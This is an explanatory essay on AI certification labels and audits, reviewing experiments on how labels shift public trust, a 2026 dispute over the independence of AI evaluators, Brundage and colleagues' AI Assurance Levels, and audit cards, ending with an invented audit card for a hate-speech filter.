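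A certification label is a seal that shows customers a product has met some standard. In most experiments so far, labels have raised people's reported trust in an AI system.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 people in Switzerland to rate their trust in AI systems from 0 to 100. They then introduced a label covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and asked participants to rate the same systems again with it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis and hiring, and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes uses such as recommending music. By convention, these effects are small to medium. Everyone saw the label, so there was no control group, and some of the increase may have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

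de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by comparing separate groups in three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 people. In the largest, which used a sample chosen to represent the UK population, the label raised trust by about 0.8 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. People in the other group read that the system had not received a label, so part of the difference may be distrust of a system that seemed to lack something. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less. This could hurt a small vendor with a good product and no money for an audit.

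In the second experiment, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust by 0.4 to 0.6 points more than a plain label did. People who saw the longer label learned more about what the certifier had looked for, but not how thoroughly it had looked.

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested labels that were not based on any audit. Pfeuffer showed 100 people pictures of imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with randomly assigned red, yellow or green labels. Participants had read that the colours showed how well a product met the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI. Their trust in a product and willingness to use it rose with each level from red to green. They rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow one, so a vendor whose product would get a red label has a reason to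 avoid voluntary labelling.

People who reported knowing more about AI responded more strongly to the labels' colours. Believing the labels was reasonable, since they had no other information about the products, but knowledge of AI did not protect them from an unsupported label.

### What people think a label means

Whether a seal increases trust in an AI system can depend on who issued it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust, but that trust rose among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, although they understood these seals least. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people had mixed feelings about companies certifying themselves, and one wanted a central body so that companies could not invent their own labels.

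People may also read more into a label than the certifier intended. Of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed, 11 understood the security criteria roughly as intended, but only two understood "fair user interaction". Some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Researchers who studied early online shopping found a similar "expectation gap". A seal covered a website's business and security practices, but shoppers took it as a sign of good products.

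None of these experiments tested whether people trust a system more after a thorough audit than after a superficial one. A direct test would give people two reports with the same verdict on the same system, one from an audit that could have found a serious fault and one from an audit that could not. Without such a test, a rise in trust after people see a label is evidence that labels persuade people, but not that labels help them judge which systems to trust.

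### What people do

People's answers about trust can differ from their behaviour. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, but 66% said they used AI regularly. The usage figure is itself self-reported, and people may use a system they distrust because their employer requires it.

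Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, came closest to testing whether people trust a system more when it has passed a stronger check. In an online experiment, they asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let a financial adviser invest. One group had a human adviser. The other three each had an AI adviser, which came with no assurance, a certificate from the German inspection company TÜV, or a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. Such a proof covers every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases someone tried.

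| AI adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

Neither the trust ratings nor the investments differed significantly between the three AI advisers. The higher median for the verified adviser may be real, but it could easily be chance. The assurances did make people more confident that they understood what the adviser did. On a five-point scale, people rated their understanding at 2.95 without assurance and 3.3 with a proof. They had not seen the proof, so they felt better informed without having learned much about how the adviser worked.

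This result doesn't show that people ignore the quality of evidence, because the certificate and the proof differed in subject as well as strength. The certificate covered the company's standards and processes, while the proof covered the results. The money was also imaginary, so the investment reflects what people said they would do more than what they actually do.

In another experiment, people worked with an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of the study, reports that before use, the 644 participants gave certified systems an average trust score of 3.53 and uncertified ones 3.19. After use, the system's reliability affected trust most, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. A certified system that performed badly violated people's expectations more than an uncertified one did, which indirectly lowered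 their trust. But the certificate also helped people follow an unreliable system's advice when that advice was correct.

Experience can correct the first impression a certificate gives, but only if people find out when the system is wrong. A laboratory worker can check an AI system's answer against a culture dish. A rejected job applicant usually can't learn whether the score was fair, and people on a moderated platform don't see the harmless posts a filter removed. Certificates matter most in cases like these, where the public also has the hardest time noticing a misleading one.

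### Who counts as a trusted evaluator

If people's trust in a verdict depends on who issued it, a dispute about the evaluators can affect that trust as much as a dispute about the evidence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes such a dispute in September 2026. Some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics singled out people at METR and other evaluators for ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

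Critics pointed out that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. They also noted that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. METR answered that it takes no funding from frontier companies, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating the models.

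The two accusations suggest opposite biases, since someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might exaggerate the danger, while someone with friends at an AI company might play it down. METR's answer about funding addresses only one way a company could influence it. Its answer about timing matters for the Hugging Face investigation but doesn't settle who at METR should work on later projects at OpenAI. METR could address that by disclosing close relationships and keeping anyone who has them off those projects.

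Shared beliefs are harder to manage, because many people with the right skills entered the field out of concern about the dangers. Excluding them would leave few experts, and choosing only unconcerned people would create a different bias. Readers can check for bias more directly when an evaluator publishes its evidence, since a sceptic can repeat a test without sharing the tester's opinions. When a company redacts the evidence, as Anthropic did with much of METR's, readers have to rely more on the evaluator's reputation, and attacks on that reputation do more damage.

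The proposed alternatives have conflicts of their own. Curi mentions the contractor Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI complained that many existing tests measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. These companies have the expertise and a strong motive to find a rival's faults, but they also have reasons to exaggerate those faults and to learn from what they see. A former adviser to President Trump proposed the programmer John Carmack.

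The White House preferred to let the industry find ways to police itself, and one official said the companies first had to agree on what they wanted. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI-risk non-profit, replied that the companies' voluntary efforts were good but depended on their goodwill. No single evaluator is likely to satisfy everyone, which is another reason to have a second team examine the same evidence separately.

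### AI Assurance Levels

People can also judge an audit better if they know how much it could have found. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to provide this information.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some with safeguards off, and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
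| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; some access to models' internals, with logs, records and interviews across departments | Negligence; favourable results that the company selected; ignored policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
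| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independently chosen teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception by a company with large resources | Very little, if the checks work as intended |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion describes only what one team found. At AAL-3, an auditor might conclude from records of computing power that no secret training run above an agreed size took place anywhere in the company.

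When Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026, AAL-1 matched the best existing practice. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, but thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might not be ready until 2027, even with heavy investment. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, but it studied one question, whereas an AAL-2 audit covers a company's practices more broadly.

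A higher assurance level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, which may be that the company is unsafe. Given the expectation gap, many people would probably read "very high assurance" as "very safe", so auditors should never publish the level without the conclusion. The levels also rank audits without measuring how often each kind misses a fault. Planted-fault tests could help estimate this, and readers could then judge how much to trust a pass.

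Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a company changes its model. They also propose a body to check the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, similar to the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits but would also have to meet the stricter rules on independence. At AAL-3, those rules forbid the audited company to pay the auditor.

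### Audit cards

An assurance level compresses an audit into one number. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a fuller summary that auditors could publish separately or include in an existing report. It covers six features:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated, and when the result will become out of date;
- how they did it;
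- what access, time and money they had;
- how they were chosen and paid;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors.

Throughout the card, auditors also have to justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations.

Staufer and colleagues used this template to score 20 reports on frontier AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested and 1.15 for how they had tested it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Seventeen reports gave no information on how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and the other three gave a little.

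Many of the 20 were developers' reports on their own models, and the developers may have seen no need to explain who chose and paid the evaluators. The scores also measure how fully a report describes the work, not how good the work was. A report could still get a 2 for outside review by admitting there was none and explaining why. This rewards honesty, but a reader who added up the scores could mistake a candid account of a weak audit for a strong one.

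### A card for an imaginary filter

In this invented example, a company sells a closed moderation filter and claims that it catches 95% of hateful English posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Three university researchers test the claim and publish this card.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Three researchers who have tested other hate-speech filters. One used to advise a competitor of the vendor. |
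| What | The vendor's claim about English posts, tested from 1 to 14 March at the default threshold. The result lapses if the vendor changes the model or the threshold. |
| How | The researchers sent 2,000 hateful and 2,000 harmless posts. The filter caught 1,840 of the hateful posts (92%) and flagged 60 of the harmless ones (3%). |
| Access and resources | Black-box access through an ordinary customer account, two weeks of work and $6,000. |
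| Selection and payment | The researchers chose the project and their university paid. The vendor could correct facts in the draft but could not change the findings. |
| Review | A statistician outside the team repeated the calculations. The card gives an address for corrections. |
| Justification | A quarter of the hateful posts contained no slurs or threats, because earlier tests found that filters often miss such posts. |
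| Assumptions | The filter treated the researchers like any other customer, and the vendor did not change it during the test. Three people labelled each post, and the researchers treated the majority's answer as correct. |
| Limitations | The researchers could not see the weights, the training data, the vendor's own test results or posts from customers' platforms. They tested no other language. |

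The margins of error are about 1.2 percentage points for the catch rate and 0.7 for the false-alarm rate, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the filter did worse than the vendor claimed. But the vendor could reply that it had tested a different mix of posts. The filter caught 1,490 of the 1,500 openly hateful posts (99%) and 350 of the 500 subtler ones (70%). With equal numbers of each, its overall catch rate would have been about 85%. A customer would learn more from the two separate rates than from the overall rate.

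Because they lack access, the researchers also can't tell whether the vendor trained the filter on some of the same posts, which would inflate the 92%, or whether it ran a similar test, got a worse result and kept it private. They don't know how common hateful posts are on any customer's platform. If 1% of posts were hateful, only about 24% of the filter's flags would be correct.

The researchers also had to decide whether to publish their test posts, since the vendor could train the filter on them. They could keep the posts private and let a second university rerun the test under a confidentiality agreement. If they do this, the card should disclose the arrangement, because readers would be relying on the word of both universities.

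This audit would fall short of AAL-1, which includes some internal information and access to several versions of the system. It is still useful to a customer choosing a filter, because the researchers measured the outputs that the claim describes. It would be poor evidence for a claim that the vendor never trains on customers' private messages, since the researchers could not inspect the training data.
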